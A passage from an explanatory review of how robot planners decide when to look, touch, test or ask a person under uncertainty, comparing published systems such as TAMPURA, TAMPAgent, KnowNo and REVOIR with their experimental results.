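| Planner with known and unknown facts | 100% | 80% | 70% |

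The gap on the two tasks with hidden facts is large even for ten runs, at 8 and 7 successes against at most 1, but its cause is less clear. The alternatives used the same vision-language model and had the same list of actions, including the tests. But they lacked both an explicit "unknown" and a conventional planner, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Some of their failures also had little to do with testing, such as repeating actions that had already failed or giving answers in the wrong format.

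The first task shows the opposite problem, in which a robot tests when it has nothing to learn. Describing the scene and letting a language model plan succeeded every time, but scored 0.49 on a measure of efficiency where 1 means always taking the shortest route. Zhao and colleagues found that the alternatives to their planner tended to take extra steps here because they failed to detect that the robot could act directly. Their own planner scored 1.00 because its preconditions ruled out looking when every relevant fact was already known. Their planner was much less efficient on the harder tasks, scoring 0.32 on the drawer and 0.46 on the boxes. Allowing for failed runs, the drawer score means a successful run took roughly two and a half times as many steps as necessary.

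OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, so the failures of the alternatives are poor evidence about whether a current model would include opening a drawer in its plan without a planner's help. A current model would probably also assess photographs more accurately, which could raise the planner's own scores.

Zhao and colleagues then ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics with a camera on its arm. Three cups stood on two tables, and Spot couldn't see from its normal viewpoint whether they were empty. It walked up to the cups, looked into them from above and took an empty one to the bin. This video demonstration shows that the same questions and actions can work on a physical robot, but it included no success rate or competing method.

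The paper also argues that opening every drawer before starting work would take far too long in a large home. That is plausible, but none of the four alternatives inspected everything first, so the experiments don't measure how much time selective testing saves.

### Tests that move things

Zhao and colleagues assume that an action either changes the world or provides information, but not both. This is reasonable for looking but not for pushing, which provides information and also moves the object. Yuan and Holladay designed their system to handle this problem.

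Their planner also begins by assuming good results. It models a push as an action that makes an object both "checked" and "movable", and picking the object up requires "movable", so a push comes before every pick. Because this is task and motion planning, making a new plan is slow, which gives the robot a reason to save as much of an old plan as it can. After each step, the robot goes through the following loop:

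1. It observes where the objects and its arm are now, keeps the facts it has already learned, and stops if it has reached the goal.
2. It goes through the rest of the plan and removes every action that can no longer work.
3. It checks whether it can start the next remaining action from its present position. If not, it plans a short "bridge" of new actions that leads to that action or, failing that, to a later one.
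4. It carries out the next action. If this is a test, it compares the scene before and after, records the result and changes the goal if necessary.

If the robot can't find a bridge, or has no usable actions left, it makes a new plan from scratch.

In Yuan and Holladay's example, a red mug and a can are on a table, and the robot must put every movable object on an orange mat. It pushes the mug, which doesn't move. The robot removes the steps for picking up, carrying and placing the mug from its plan, and removes the mug from its goal. Three planned arm movements would now hit the mug, so the robot removes those too. The push on the can is still useful, but the arm is in the wrong place to begin it. The robot adds one movement to bring the arm into position and continues with the old plan.

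The main experiment used four kinds of test in simulation, each with an easy version with two or three objects and a hard version with four to six. Yuan and Holladay compared their method with a baseline that replans from scratch whenever the scene differs from what the plan expected. They ran 40 trials of each method for each kind of test.

| Test | Response to a bad result | Successes with plan repair | Successes when replanning from scratch |
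|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object to see whether it moves | Leave it where it is | 38 | 37 |
| Draw a stroke to see whether a pen has ink | Put the pen back on the table | 39 | 40 |
| Pull a handle to see whether a drawer opens | Leave the drawer's object on the table | 36 | 36 |
| Lift a container to see whether it is empty | Pour out the contents, then put it on the mat | 39 | 32 |
| Total out of 160 | | 152 | 145 |

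Almost all of the difference comes from the hard version of the container task, where plan repair succeeded 19 times out of 20 and the baseline 13. Across the other seven settings, plan repair succeeded 133 times and the baseline 132. The baseline spent much longer replanning in the hard container task, and Yuan and Holladay capped planning time, so it may often have run out of time.

The savings in time are clearer. In trials where both methods succeeded, plan repair was faster on average in seven of the eight settings. The exception was the easy drawer task, where it took 181 seconds and the baseline took 146. In the hard versions, plan repair cut the total time by 44 percent for pushing objects (from 903 to 508 seconds), 35 percent for pens (from 271 to 177) and 65 percent for containers (from 367 to 128). Replanning time fell by as much as 91 percent. Plan repair sometimes made the robot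 carry out more actions, because a patched plan can be less direct than a new one, but the saving in computation usually outweighed this. In the 152 successful trials, the robot fell back on a completely new plan only 14 times.

The method also handled surprises unrelated to tests. It succeeded in all ten trials in which an object was randomly relocated during the task, to simulate someone or something else moving it, and in all ten in which the robot sometimes failed to pick up an object. It also completed all five trials of a combined task, in which the robot had to find the working pens and the empty, movable mugs and store them in a drawer.

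Yuan and Holladay tried only the push and the pen stroke on a real robot, a Franka arm with two depth cameras. They gave the system three-dimensional models of the objects and labels identifying them. To test a pen, the robot compared photographs of the paper before and after the stroke. To test whether an object was movable, the arm advanced until it touched the object, then pushed, stopping if the force reached the 10-newton limit. In three scenes with two objects each, the robot moved both a mug and a can when both were free, left the mug behind when it was fixed in place, and separated a working marker from an empty one. As with Spot, these were demonstrations without a success rate.

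These results don't measure how much a robot gains from testing, because the baseline used the same pushes, strokes, pulls and lifts and differed only in how it repaired its plans. The difference between 152 and 145 successes therefore measures the benefit of efficient replanning. Measuring the benefit of testing would have required a robot that skips the tests and, for example, tries to pick up every object straight away.

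Xiao and colleagues come closer to that comparison. Their system, HUME, uses a language model to guess facts the robot is missing, such as which cupboard holds the plates. They gave the same kind of guesses to two versions of a conventional planner. The first treated the guesses as facts, while the second treated them as unknown and planned actions to verify them. The second version succeeded more often and took more direct routes, in simulation and in a real home, where a wheeled Fetch robot attempted five tasks three times each. The experimenters retried failed movements and put dropped objects back by hand, so the home trials compare the plans rather than the robot's overall reliability.

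### No price and no second opinion

Neither Zhao and colleagues' planner nor Yuan and Holladay's weighs the inconvenience of a test against what the robot might learn from it. If a precondition requires a known fact and the fact is unknown, the robot tests, however likely the answer and however inconvenient the test. In the first chicken example, such a planner would use the probe at a 1 percent chance of undercooking as readily as at 30 percent, although only the 30 percent chance justifies using it. The large penalty for relying on a guess in Xiao and colleagues' system doesn't fix this, because it doesn't depend on how likely the guess is to be right. They chose not to use probabilities because language models and similar systems don't yet provide reliable ones, and they warn that their robot may be too optimistic when a decision carries risk. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic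 Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) takes a probability for each fact from a vision-language model, which allows a planner to treat a near-certainty differently from an even chance.

Both planners also treat the result of a test as correct. In Zhao and colleagues' system, a known fact never becomes unknown again unless an action changes it, and in Yuan and Holladay's, the robot doesn't repeat a test after a bad result. Replanning offers little protection against a mistaken good result, because the robot replans when what it sees differs from the plan's prediction. If it misjudges a full cup as empty when the plan predicted an empty one, it sees no difference and doesn't replan.

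### Where the tests come from

A planner can insert only tests that somebody has described to it. Zhao and colleagues wrote their system's tests by hand, along with the conditions for using each one, and list this among the system's limitations. Designers need to specify the preconditions of actions with the same care. If no designer has made "the owner doesn't need this letter" a precondition of shredding, nothing prompts the planner to add a step for asking the owner first.

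Xiao and colleagues use a language model for part of this work. For each guess, the model also proposes a situation in which the robot could verify it. To check whether there is a plate in the fridge, the robot must be at the fridge with the door open, and to check the plate's colour, it must be holding the plate. When a person asked for a zero-sugar drink, the robot guessed that one was in the fridge, picked up a drink, saw that it was the wrong kind, and found the right one on the kitchen island. The system can also test guesses about what an action does. A second robot, which had to defrost food for 40 seconds, guessed that a microwave button would add 10 seconds. It pressed the button, saw the display rise by only 5, and used the corrected figure to set the time.

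The system still takes a guess as true if the language model proposes no way to verify it. The instruction must also name the properties the robot needs to check. One of the home tasks was to serve a heated chicken burger, which specifies that the burger must contain chicken and be hot. The robot would not check whether the meat is cooked through unless a designer had already made that a precondition of serving.

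## What changes when the planner tracks probabilities?

The planners in the last section count a cup as known to be empty after a single look, however unreliable the look is. A planner that tracks probabilities can set a stricter condition, such as requiring at least 99 percent confidence that a cup is empty before the robot may throw it away. In *Domain and Plan Representation for Task and Motion Planning in Uncertain Domains*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez say a robot knows a fact when it gives the fact a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the designer chooses. The precondition for throwing the cup away can still be "known to be empty", but one look may no longer satisfy it.

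### Two looks into a cup

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot starts with a 70 percent belief that a cup is empty. Its camera check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not there is anything in the cup. If the check reports "empty", the new probability is:

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 95.5%

The top line is the chance that the cup is empty and the check reports so. The bottom line adds the chance that the check wrongly reports "empty" for a cup with something in it. The result is still below 99 percent, so the robot looks again. If the second check also reports "empty", and its errors are independent of the first, the probability becomes:

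(0.955 × 0.90) / (0.955 × 0.90 + 0.045 × 0.10) ≈ 99.5%

The planner therefore schedules two looks before the throw. It can reach the same answer by working backwards. To finish at 99 percent, the robot must be at about 91.7 percent before the last "empty" result and at 55 percent before the one preceding it. The robot is at 70 percent, so two "empty" results are enough, though it would need three if it were at 50 percent.

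This plan assumes that both looks return "empty", which happens only 57 percent of the time. If the second look contradicts the first, they cancel out and the robot is back at 70 percent. A robot that keeps looking until it is 99 percent sure either way needs about 2.8 looks on average. A belief limited to known true, known false and unknown cannot represent the robot's 95.5 percent confidence after one "empty" result, so it gives the planner no reason to look again.

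### Working backwards from a belief

Like the replanners in the last section, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's planner assumes a single result for each action and replans after surprises, but it works backwards from a goal that specifies how sure the robot must be. Planning for every possible result and weighting each by its probability would be ideal, but they considered this to require too much computation for a robot that handles many movable objects.

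In one example, a robot must find and silence an alarm somewhere in a house. The planner works backwards to produce a plan for each room, in which the robot goes there, checks for the alarm and silences it. It compares these plans by dividing the cost of each check by the probability of the result the plan needs. Suppose each check has a base cost of 1, and the alarm is in room C with 80 percent probability and in room A with 20 percent. Finding it in C then has a cost of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and finding it in A has a cost of 1/0.2 = 5. The robot goes to C, finds no alarm, updates its belief and makes a new plan to go to A.

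The robot also doesn't know exactly where the doors are in the walls. It has a wide-angle sensor with low accuracy and a narrow one with high accuracy, which misses the door if the robot aims it badly. The planner therefore schedules one look with the wide-angle sensor, two with the narrow one and then a move through the doorway. In the run that Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe, the first look with the narrow sensor reduced the uncertainty enough, so the robot skipped the second.

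That plan required only a 50 percent chance that the robot had located the door accurately enough to get through. The threshold was this low because a failed attempt carried a small penalty, and the planner would have required better odds if the penalty had been larger. At the next door, the robot failed twice before it got through.

A robot can improve its odds of success by taking more looks before it acts. Suppose a gripper can pick up a mug if the robot's estimate of its position is within 2 centimetres, and the error of each look has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. One look then gives a 68 percent chance of being close enough. Averaging four independent looks halves the standard deviation and raises the chance to about 95 percent. The planner can choose how many looks to take based on how bad a missed grasp would be.

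Dividing an action's cost by its probability of success gives the average cost of repeating it until it works. This is suitable for going through a doorway, which the robot can attempt again, but not for lifting a wine glass, which might break. If lifting the glass costs 1 and has a 5 percent chance of breaking it, the formula gives 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The risk of breakage adds only about 5 percent to the cost because the formula assumes that the robot can try again with the same glass. A designer who uses this formula has to add a separate limit on the risk of any action that the robot cannot repeat.

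### Feeling for an object before grasping it

Each time the robot failed to get through a door, it learned something about where the door was, but its planner could not choose an attempt in order to learn this. In *Robust Grasping Under Object Pose Uncertainty*, Hsiao, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez built a system in which an attempted grasp also serves as a test.

Their robot, an arm with a three-fingered hand, has to grasp an object of known shape in a particular place, as it would before using a tool. A camera supplies rough probabilities for the object's position on the table and the direction it faces. The robot then refines them by touch:

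1. It picks the most likely position and begins the grasp as if the object were there.
2. It stops the arm at the first contact and carefully closes each finger until that touches something too.
3. It raises the probability of positions that would explain those contacts and lowers the rest. If it reaches the end of the movement without touching anything, that is also evidence.
4. It adds up the probability of all the positions in which its intended grasp would be wrong. If this risk is below a set limit, it completes the grasp and lifts the object. Otherwise it tries again from the new most likely position.

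The update also allows for the chance that touching the object has moved it. Zhao and colleagues left this out of their planner by assuming that a test never changes the world. The last step directly limits the probability of a bad grasp, so a designer could set a stricter limit for a full glass than for a sponge.

Repeating the same grasp doesn't always help. If the robot has to pick up a long object by the middle, closing its fingers around the object doesn't show how far along its length the hand is. The system therefore has extra movements just for gathering information, such as touching another surface. It can choose between movements by comparing the risk it expects to face after each one. Looking one movement ahead is usually enough, but sometimes a touch that barely reduces the risk makes the next touch far more informative. A short search is enough to find such pairs of touches,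 which are useful only together. Hsiao and colleagues found that looking two movements ahead could help the robot finish sooner, and that looking further ahead brought no advantage.

### Choosing where to look in a kitchen

In *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019), Garrett, Paxton and colleagues combined probabilities with replanning for a robot arm in a kitchen, where drawers, boxes and the robot itself can block the camera's view. Their system stores its belief about each object as a set of weighted possible positions, called particles. These can represent an object that is probably behind one of two boxes and certainly not between them.

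The planner prices each look by its chance of success:

cost = c + r × (1 − p) / p

Here c is the cost of a successful look, r is the cost of recovering from a failed one, and p is the probability of success. If c is 1 and r is 3, perhaps because the robot has to close a drawer again, the planner assigns the look a cost of 4 when p is 50 percent and about 1.3 when p is 90 percent. To estimate p, the planner combines the chances that the object is in a given place, that nothing blocks the camera's view of that place, and that the detector will notice the object.

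Tracking probabilities lets the planner decide what to move. In one of the paper's examples, an object is equally likely to be behind box A or box C. To check both places with one look, the robot would have to move both boxes first. The planner can instead choose to look only behind A, which requires moving one box, and replan if the object isn't there.

A robot that constantly replans may drive to one spot to pick up an object, then make a new plan on arrival that begins by driving to a different spot. Each plan is reasonable, but the robot may never pick anything up. The system prevents this by making each new plan keep the remaining steps, objects and grasps of the previous one wherever possible, while recalculating positions and paths. It also delays calculating most arm and base movements until the robot is about to make them.

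Garrett and colleagues tested four versions of the system on 25 simulated problems for each of four tasks, with up to ten minutes of planning time per problem:

| Task | Success with neither improvement | Success with both | Average planning time with both, when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a block is in the bottom drawer | 96% | 100% | 26 s |
| Put a block in a drawer that a tall box keeps from closing | 80% | 88% | 108 s |
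| Find a block in the wrong drawer and move it to the right one | 52% | 80% | 232 s |
| Find a block behind boxes and cook it | 20% | 100% | 203 s |

In the third task, the robot usually opened the bottom drawer, saw no block, and concluded that the block must be in the top one. All four versions used the same probabilistic beliefs, so the gains come from more efficient replanning and don't measure what the probabilities added. The system also ran on a real arm in a kitchen, where it looked inside a drawer, moved an object between drawers and cooked a tin of Spam, but the paper gives no success rate for these runs. The probabilities covered only where objects were, and the planner counted the food as cooked once the robot had pressed the button on the stove.

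### Counting the results the robot does not want

The formula for scoring an observation still assumes the robot can recover from failure. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (Curtis, Matheos and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Its planner, TAMPURA, tracks several possible results for each action, including ones that make the goal unreachable.

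An engineer first describes what each action requires, what it will certainly do and what it might do. Picking up an object might leave it in the gripper, and might break it. The description adds that the odds depend on whether the robot believes the object is made of glass, but the engineer doesn't have to supply the odds themselves. TAMPURA works them out before the robot moves:

1. It makes a batch of optimistic plans, in which every action has the result that the planner wants.
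2. It tries actions from these plans in a simulator and counts how often each result occurs. It concentrates on the actions whose odds are least clear, and uses the counts to make better plans to try next.
3. It turns the counts into a small model of the whole decision, with the bad results included, and finds the best choice of action for each belief the robot might reach.
4. The robot carries out the first action, updates its belief and chooses again.

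The planner can add a test to the plan at the third step. If glass objects break more often than plastic ones, picking up an unidentified object has a branch in which it breaks. Inspecting the object first can make that outcome less likely, and the planner will choose to inspect if the lower risk is worth the extra step, even if nobody has made "known not to be glass" a precondition for picking it up.

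Curtis and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, the robot has to put every object of a certain kind into a bowl, and it can use its wrist camera to look more closely at objects it isn't sure about. In another, it has to slide a puck into a target area without knowing the friction. Aiming straight for the target will probably miss, so a better strategy is to give the puck a few small pushes that keep it within reach, work out the friction from how far it slides, and then push it to the target.

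The table compares TAMPURA with three simpler planners over 20 trials per task. A score near 1 means the robot almost always reached the goal in a few steps. The planners in the second and third columns use the same simulated odds as TAMPURA but plan for only one result of each action, as earlier belief-space planners did. The planner in the last column instead treats every possible result as equally likely.

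| Task | TAMPURA | Plans for the likeliest result | Plans for a chosen result, at a higher cost if it is unlikely | Treats all results as equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort objects by kind | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Stack cubes in uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Find a hidden die | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Slide a puck to a target | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
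| Collect blocks while losing track of its own position | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

Weighing every result made no difference when the robot stacked cubes. Curtis and colleagues explain that the robot could recover from most failures in that task, and that each action had few possible observations. The advantage was clearest for finding the die and collecting blocks. It is less certain for the puck, where, with 20 trials, each score has a standard error of about 0.1. The tasks with unrecoverable mistakes also tended to have more possible observations, so the experiment can't show how much of the advantage came from irreversibility alone.

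The last column comes closest to showing the effect of the probabilities alone. Without them, the robot searching for the die was as likely to look behind a small object as a large one, although a large one can hide more. But this planner also lacked information from the simulations about when the arm can't reach an object or hold it in a certain way, and some of its failures came from attempting such movements.

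A real robot arm running TAMPURA looked for a small cube among cups and other objects, and moved the larger objects first. In a second demonstration, the arm put cubes into a bowl while a person's hand moved around the table. The robot kept a map of where the hand might be. The probability for each spot faded with time since the camera had last seen something there. The robot picked up cubes in the order least likely to cause a collision, and sometimes waited for the hand to move away. Curtis and colleagues report these runs only as demonstrations.

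### What the probabilities cost

TAMPURA took between 21 and 129 seconds per action on average, depending on the task, while the version without simulated odds took between 1 and 15. The researchers had not tried to make it fast, and faster simulators would help. But two minutes is a long time to wait for a robot to choose an action, and most of the tasks took five to ten actions.

Somebody also has to supply the planner's probabilities. In the cup example, somebody has to try the camera check on many full and empty cups to find out that it is right 90 percent of the time. If the check is really right only 75 percent of the time, two "empty" results raise the probability that the cup is empty from 70 to 95.5 percent, but the robot calculates 99.5 percent. It will then throw away a cup with something in it almost nine times as often as it predicts. TAMPURA's probabilities come from a simulator,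 so they are wrong wherever the simulated glass is tougher than the real glass.

Curtis and colleagues also leave users of their planner to decide how to represent beliefs, how to group similar ones and how to update them after each observation. They warn that this work takes considerable effort and may require expertise in perception, statistics, planning and control. In a home, such a robot would regularly encounter objects and uncertainties that nobody had modelled.

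### Beliefs in words, checked by tools

*TAMPAgent* (Mishra, Degirmenci and colleagues, November 2026) replaced much of this modelling with a language model. An AI agent writes its belief about an apple's location in ordinary words, such as "possibly on the brown table", rather than as a numerical distribution, and revises it as the robot explores. The agent has general knowledge about kitchens, so nobody has to list the rooms, objects or likely hiding places in advance.

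The robot can't act on a sentence alone. Before it may pick up the apple, its belief about the apple's location has to pass through stricter forms:

1. At first the robot has either no idea where the apple is or a guess in words. This is enough to choose where to look.
2. When the robot looks, an image-recognition tool may find the apple and outline it in the picture.
3. When the robot is within reach, the system adds depth measurements to the outline, which gives the apple's position in three dimensions.

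The planner allows a pick only from the third form. Other tools must then find a stable grasp, an arm position that reaches it and a collision-free path. If they can't find all three, the robot doesn't move its arm, and the agent learns which condition failed.

In one run, a real robot had to move an apple from a black table to a wooden bowl. A toy penguin hid most of the apple. The first look produced an outline of 303 pixels, only one of which had a depth measurement, so the system rejected the pick. The agent inferred that the apple was probably behind the penguin, because the penguin was larger than the mustard bottle also on the table. The robot moved the penguin aside and looked again. This time the outline had 1,136 pixels, 693 of them with depth, and the robot picked up the apple. When it reached the bowl, the tools found no way to place the apple from where the robot stood, so it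 moved closer first.

Mishra and colleagues compared TAMPAgent with two other ways of using a language model to control a robot. In Code as Policies, the agent writes programs that call tools directly. In Graph as Policy, helper agents write and review a graph of tool calls before the robot moves. All three methods used GPT-6 Astra, the same tools and the same simulated two-armed robot. Each method attempted nine kitchen tasks 20 times, and every task was to put an apple on a plate.

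| Situation | Attempts per method | TAMPAgent | Code as Policies | Graph as Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple in plain view | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Something in the way of the apple or plate | 100 | 75 | 50 | 56 |
| Apple in the fridge or behind a box | 40 | 24 | 13 | 14 |
| All tasks | 180 | 139 (77.2%) | 103 (57.2%) | 110 (61.1%) |

The methods did equally well when nothing was hidden or in the way. When the apple was hidden, TAMPAgent found it in 27 of 40 attempts, and each of the other methods found it in 19. TAMPAgent was more likely to consider the fridge or the box from the start, whereas Code as Policies searched one place at a time and often ran out of time. On a simulated humanoid robot, with an older model and five attempts at each of six tasks, TAMPAgent succeeded 53.3 percent of the time and Code as Policies 6.7 percent. Comparing these two methods doesn't show how much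 written beliefs and checking every grasp and path each contributed, because TAMPAgent has both and Code as Policies has neither.

In the 100 attempts with something in the way, the robot dropped an object or wrecked the scene 20 times under Code as Policies, 11 times under Graph as Policy and 9 times under TAMPAgent. TAMPAgent did better than Graph as Policy mostly because it ran out of time less often, 16 times compared with 33. The small difference in damage contributed little.

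Giving up numerical probabilities also has a drawback. Mishra and colleagues attribute most of TAMPAgent's timeouts to the agent's lack of calibrated probabilities, because it sometimes keeps searching when it could already have acted successfully. It has no equivalent of the 99 percent threshold at which a robot stops looking into a cup. The required checks also cover only where things are and whether the arm can move them. If the robot has a clear view of a mug and a safe path to it, the pick will pass these checks even if there is hot coffee inside.

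## What prices have researchers put on looking, touching and asking?

To choose between a second look, a shake and a question, a robot needs a price for each. Zhang, Amiri and colleagues (2023) give an unusually complete list of these prices in *Multimodal embodied attribute learning by robots for object-centric action policies*.

In one study, a robot answers questions such as whether a bottle is red and empty. It can look at the object, press it, push it, or grasp it and then lift, shake or drop it. Each action loses the robot roughly one point per second it takes, from 0.5 for a look to 22 for a press. With one of the study's three sets of objects, the robot can also ask a person, which loses it 100 points. A correct answer earns 500 points and a wrong one loses 500.

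The robot plans with a kind of POMDP in which it can directly observe part of the state, such as whether it is holding the bottle, but not the properties it has to report. It must grasp a bottle before shaking it, so a shaking test also includes the time needed to pick the bottle up. In the model, most actions have a 5 percent chance of failing, and a failed action takes time but gives the robot no information.

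### Measuring how far to trust each test

The planner also needs an estimate of how often each test is right. Robots had already performed each action five or ten times on every object while recording images, sounds and forces. Zhang and colleagues trained software to recognise properties from these recordings and checked it on recordings left out of training. For each action and property, they counted the software's yes and no answers when the property was present and when it was absent.

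The planner uses these error rates as its observation model, the part of a POMDP that gives the probability of each reading in each possible state. Shaking was good at identifying heavy containers because the arm could sense the load. It was fairly good at identifying beans, which rattle, and poor at identifying green objects.

The error rates can change as the robot practises. In a second version of the system, which learns while it works, an early press gave the result "soft" for 50 percent of soft objects and 32 percent of hard ones. A later press did so for 80 percent of soft objects and 17 percent of hard ones. If an object was equally likely to be soft or hard, the robot would therefore be right about 59 percent of the time after an early press and 81 percent after a later one. This version earns 300 points for a right answer and loses 300 for a wrong one, so each percentage point of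 accuracy adds an average of 6 points. An early press would therefore earn about 54 points more than guessing, and a later one about 186 more, before the 22-point deduction for each press.

To encourage this practice, the training gives the robot extra reward for actions whose readings are still unreliable, and less for those it has already tried many times. Zhang and colleagues describe two trials in which the robot had to say whether the same Coke can was soft. Early in training, it took 55.5 seconds and answered wrongly. Later, it looked at the can, pressed it and answered correctly after 22.5 seconds.

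### A 167-second answer

In another trial, the robot had to say whether an object was yellow and whether it was metallic. The object was a red and blue bottle full of water, so the right answer was neither. The robot began by giving each of the four possible combinations a probability of 25 percent.

The robot looked first, and the reading was "not yellow, not metallic". This raised the probability of "neither" to 41 percent. A push gave the same reading and raised the probability to 60 percent. The robot then reset, looked again, tried a push that failed, and pushed once more. By then the probability of "neither" was 84 percent, and the robot reported it. The actions took 167 seconds, so it finished with 500 − 167 = 333 points. A wrong answer would have left it with −667.

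The first push mainly gave information about the material. It raised the probability that the bottle was not metallic from 60 to 82 percent, but the probability that it was not yellow only from 69 to 73 percent. A push can't detect colour, but the software still classified the bottle as "not yellow" because most of its training objects were not yellow. Because of the measured error rates, the planner gave this reading little weight.

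### Results on 36 containers

Zhang and colleagues tested the planner on 36 lidded containers of the same shape, in three colours and three weights, filled with beans, rice, glass or screws. The robot had to identify two or three of these properties. Each method made 400 attempts. The table's last column combines the average cost with the points for right and wrong answers.

| Properties to identify | Method | Average cost | Correct | Net points |
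|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Random actions | 17.6 | 24.5% | −273 |
| Two | Fixed sequence | 37.1 | 58.3% | 46 |
| Two | Planner with prices | 29.9 | 86.0% | 330 |
| Three | Random actions | 10.1 | 13.0% | −380 |
| Three | Fixed sequence | 37.1 | 37.3% | −164 |
| Three | Planner with prices | 33.9 | 90.3% | 369 |

When the robot had to identify three properties, the planner was right more than twice as often as the fixed sequence and took slightly less time. But the fixed sequence was a weak baseline, because it consisted of looking, pressing, grasping, lifting, lowering and dropping, and left out shaking, an obvious way to tell beans from screws. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore come from having better tests available, rather than from weighing how long each one takes. The trials also replayed recorded data from containers that differed only in the properties the robot had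 to identify, whereas the contents of a kitchen cupboard vary much more.

The planner also needed a model that left out irrelevant properties. When Zhang and colleagues added such properties to its model of a question about two properties, its average reward on another set of objects fell from above 150 to below 25. The planner at first carried out more tests, but fewer as the number of irrelevant properties grew further.

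A demonstration with a real arm shows why cheap tests may not be enough, even when they agree. The robot had to determine whether a pill bottle half full of beans was empty. A look, a grasp and a lift all suggested that it was, and the robot's estimated probability that the bottle was empty rose to 80 percent. The lift was a poor test because the training objects varied so much in weight that a light object could seem empty. The robot then shook the bottle three times. The probability fell to 17 percent, rose to 54 and fell to 6, and the robot correctly answered that the bottle was not empty. The readings came from recordings made by a different robot, so the demonstration is better evidence about the choice of tests than about what this arm could sense.

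### What a percentage point is worth

The prices imply an exchange rate between time and accuracy. If the robot's best answer has a probability p of being right, reporting it earns on average:

500p − 500(1 − p) = 1,000p − 500

Each percentage point added to the chance of a correct answer is therefore worth 10 points. A press, which deducts 22 points, is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 2.2 percentage points on average. The threshold is 10 percentage points for a question, which deducts 100 points, and 0.05 for a look.

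This calculation ignores the planner's discounting, which multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. With discounting, a press at 84 percent confidence would need to add about 2.6 points instead of 2.2. The calculation also treats each test as the last one, although some tests are worthwhile only in combination.

Zhang and colleagues set the gap between a right and a wrong answer by hand at 1,000 points, or almost 17 minutes of the robot's time. That gap seems too large for finding a yellow cup and too small for serving raw chicken. With the 300 points they used for the version that learns while it works, the same press would have to add 3.7 percentage points instead of 2.2. A designer can therefore make the robot test more or less by changing the points for right and wrong answers, without changing the points deducted for any test.

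### When a large reward stops the robot from testing

Zhang and colleagues found that increasing both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one made the robot explore longer. But a very large reward for success often made it answer without running any tests.

They don't explain why. The exchange rate alone suggests the opposite, because a larger reward widens the gap between a right choice and a wrong one. Discounting may be part of the reason, since each extra step reduces the later reward by 1 percent, and when the reward is very large, that can be more than a weak test adds.

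A household robot can usually also leave things alone, so a large reward can discourage testing in a simpler way. In an invented example, a robot is 80 percent sure a cup is empty. Throwing away a full cup loses 500 points, and leaving the cup alone earns nothing. The robot can check with a camera that is right 90 percent of the time. If the camera reports that the cup is not empty, the robot's confidence that it is empty falls to about 31 percent.

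If throwing away an empty cup earns 500 points, the robot should do it only when it is more than 50 percent sure the cup is empty. Checking with the camera is useful because a report that the cup isn't empty would stop the robot. If the reward is 5,000, the threshold falls to 500/5,500, or about 9 percent, and the check is worth nothing because the robot would throw the cup away whatever the camera reported.

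A designer who increases the reward for a tidy kitchen should therefore also increase the penalties for mistakes, or separately limit the probability of serious harm. Otherwise, a change meant to make the robot finish more chores could also make it ignore its tests.

### Asking a person

Asking a question takes the robot little effort but takes up somebody's attention. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave robots a way to decide when to ask without assigning a penalty to asking. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

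The KnowNo system has a language model propose several next steps and score them, then keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If only one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more are left, the robot asks the person to choose. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to work out how many options to keep. The designer picks a target, such as including the right option in 85 percent of cases, and that target determines how many questions the robot asks.

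In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo asked for help in 67 percent of trials and completed 76 percent of its tasks, compared with 51 percent without help. Across the experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 percent less help than comparison methods. But its target counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a sponge in the wrong drawer or a metal bowl in the microwave.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tested KnowNo with GPT-4 on kitchen tasks that included safety risks. KnowNo asked a question in 51.3 percent of the tasks that were already clear, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3 percent of the time. Their own method, which first gives the model similar tasks with worked explanations, reduced these figures to 6.4 and 21.6 percent with the same kind of statistical target. Both systems used much weaker language models than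 those available now, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a newer system that puts an explicit price on each question. REVOIR uses a language model to guess several things a person might want and to simulate how the person would answer a question in each case. It calculates the value of information from these simulations and asks only if that value exceeds the question's price.

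Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on cooking tasks in a text-only simulated kitchen, where a language model played a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of this user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about one-fifth as many questions. Satisfying every preference added 1 to the score and each question subtracted 0.0005, so a question was worth asking if it improved the result by as little as 0.05 percentage points. With so small a penalty, REVOIR probably asked fewer questions mostly by skipping those whose answers would hardly have helped.

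In a separate question-answering experiment, REVOIR asked less when the user could correct its mistakes afterwards. This makes sense for a robot choosing where to put a mug, because the owner can ask it to move the mug, but not for one about to shred a letter.

### Execute, ask or refuse

The systems so far choose between acting and asking. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds the option to refuse, and derives the choice from the losses that each kind of mistake causes. CATWAY sorts an instruction into four conditions. It may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible because the robot lacks something it needs, or unsafe because it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. Derner assigns these losses:

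| Robot's choice | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
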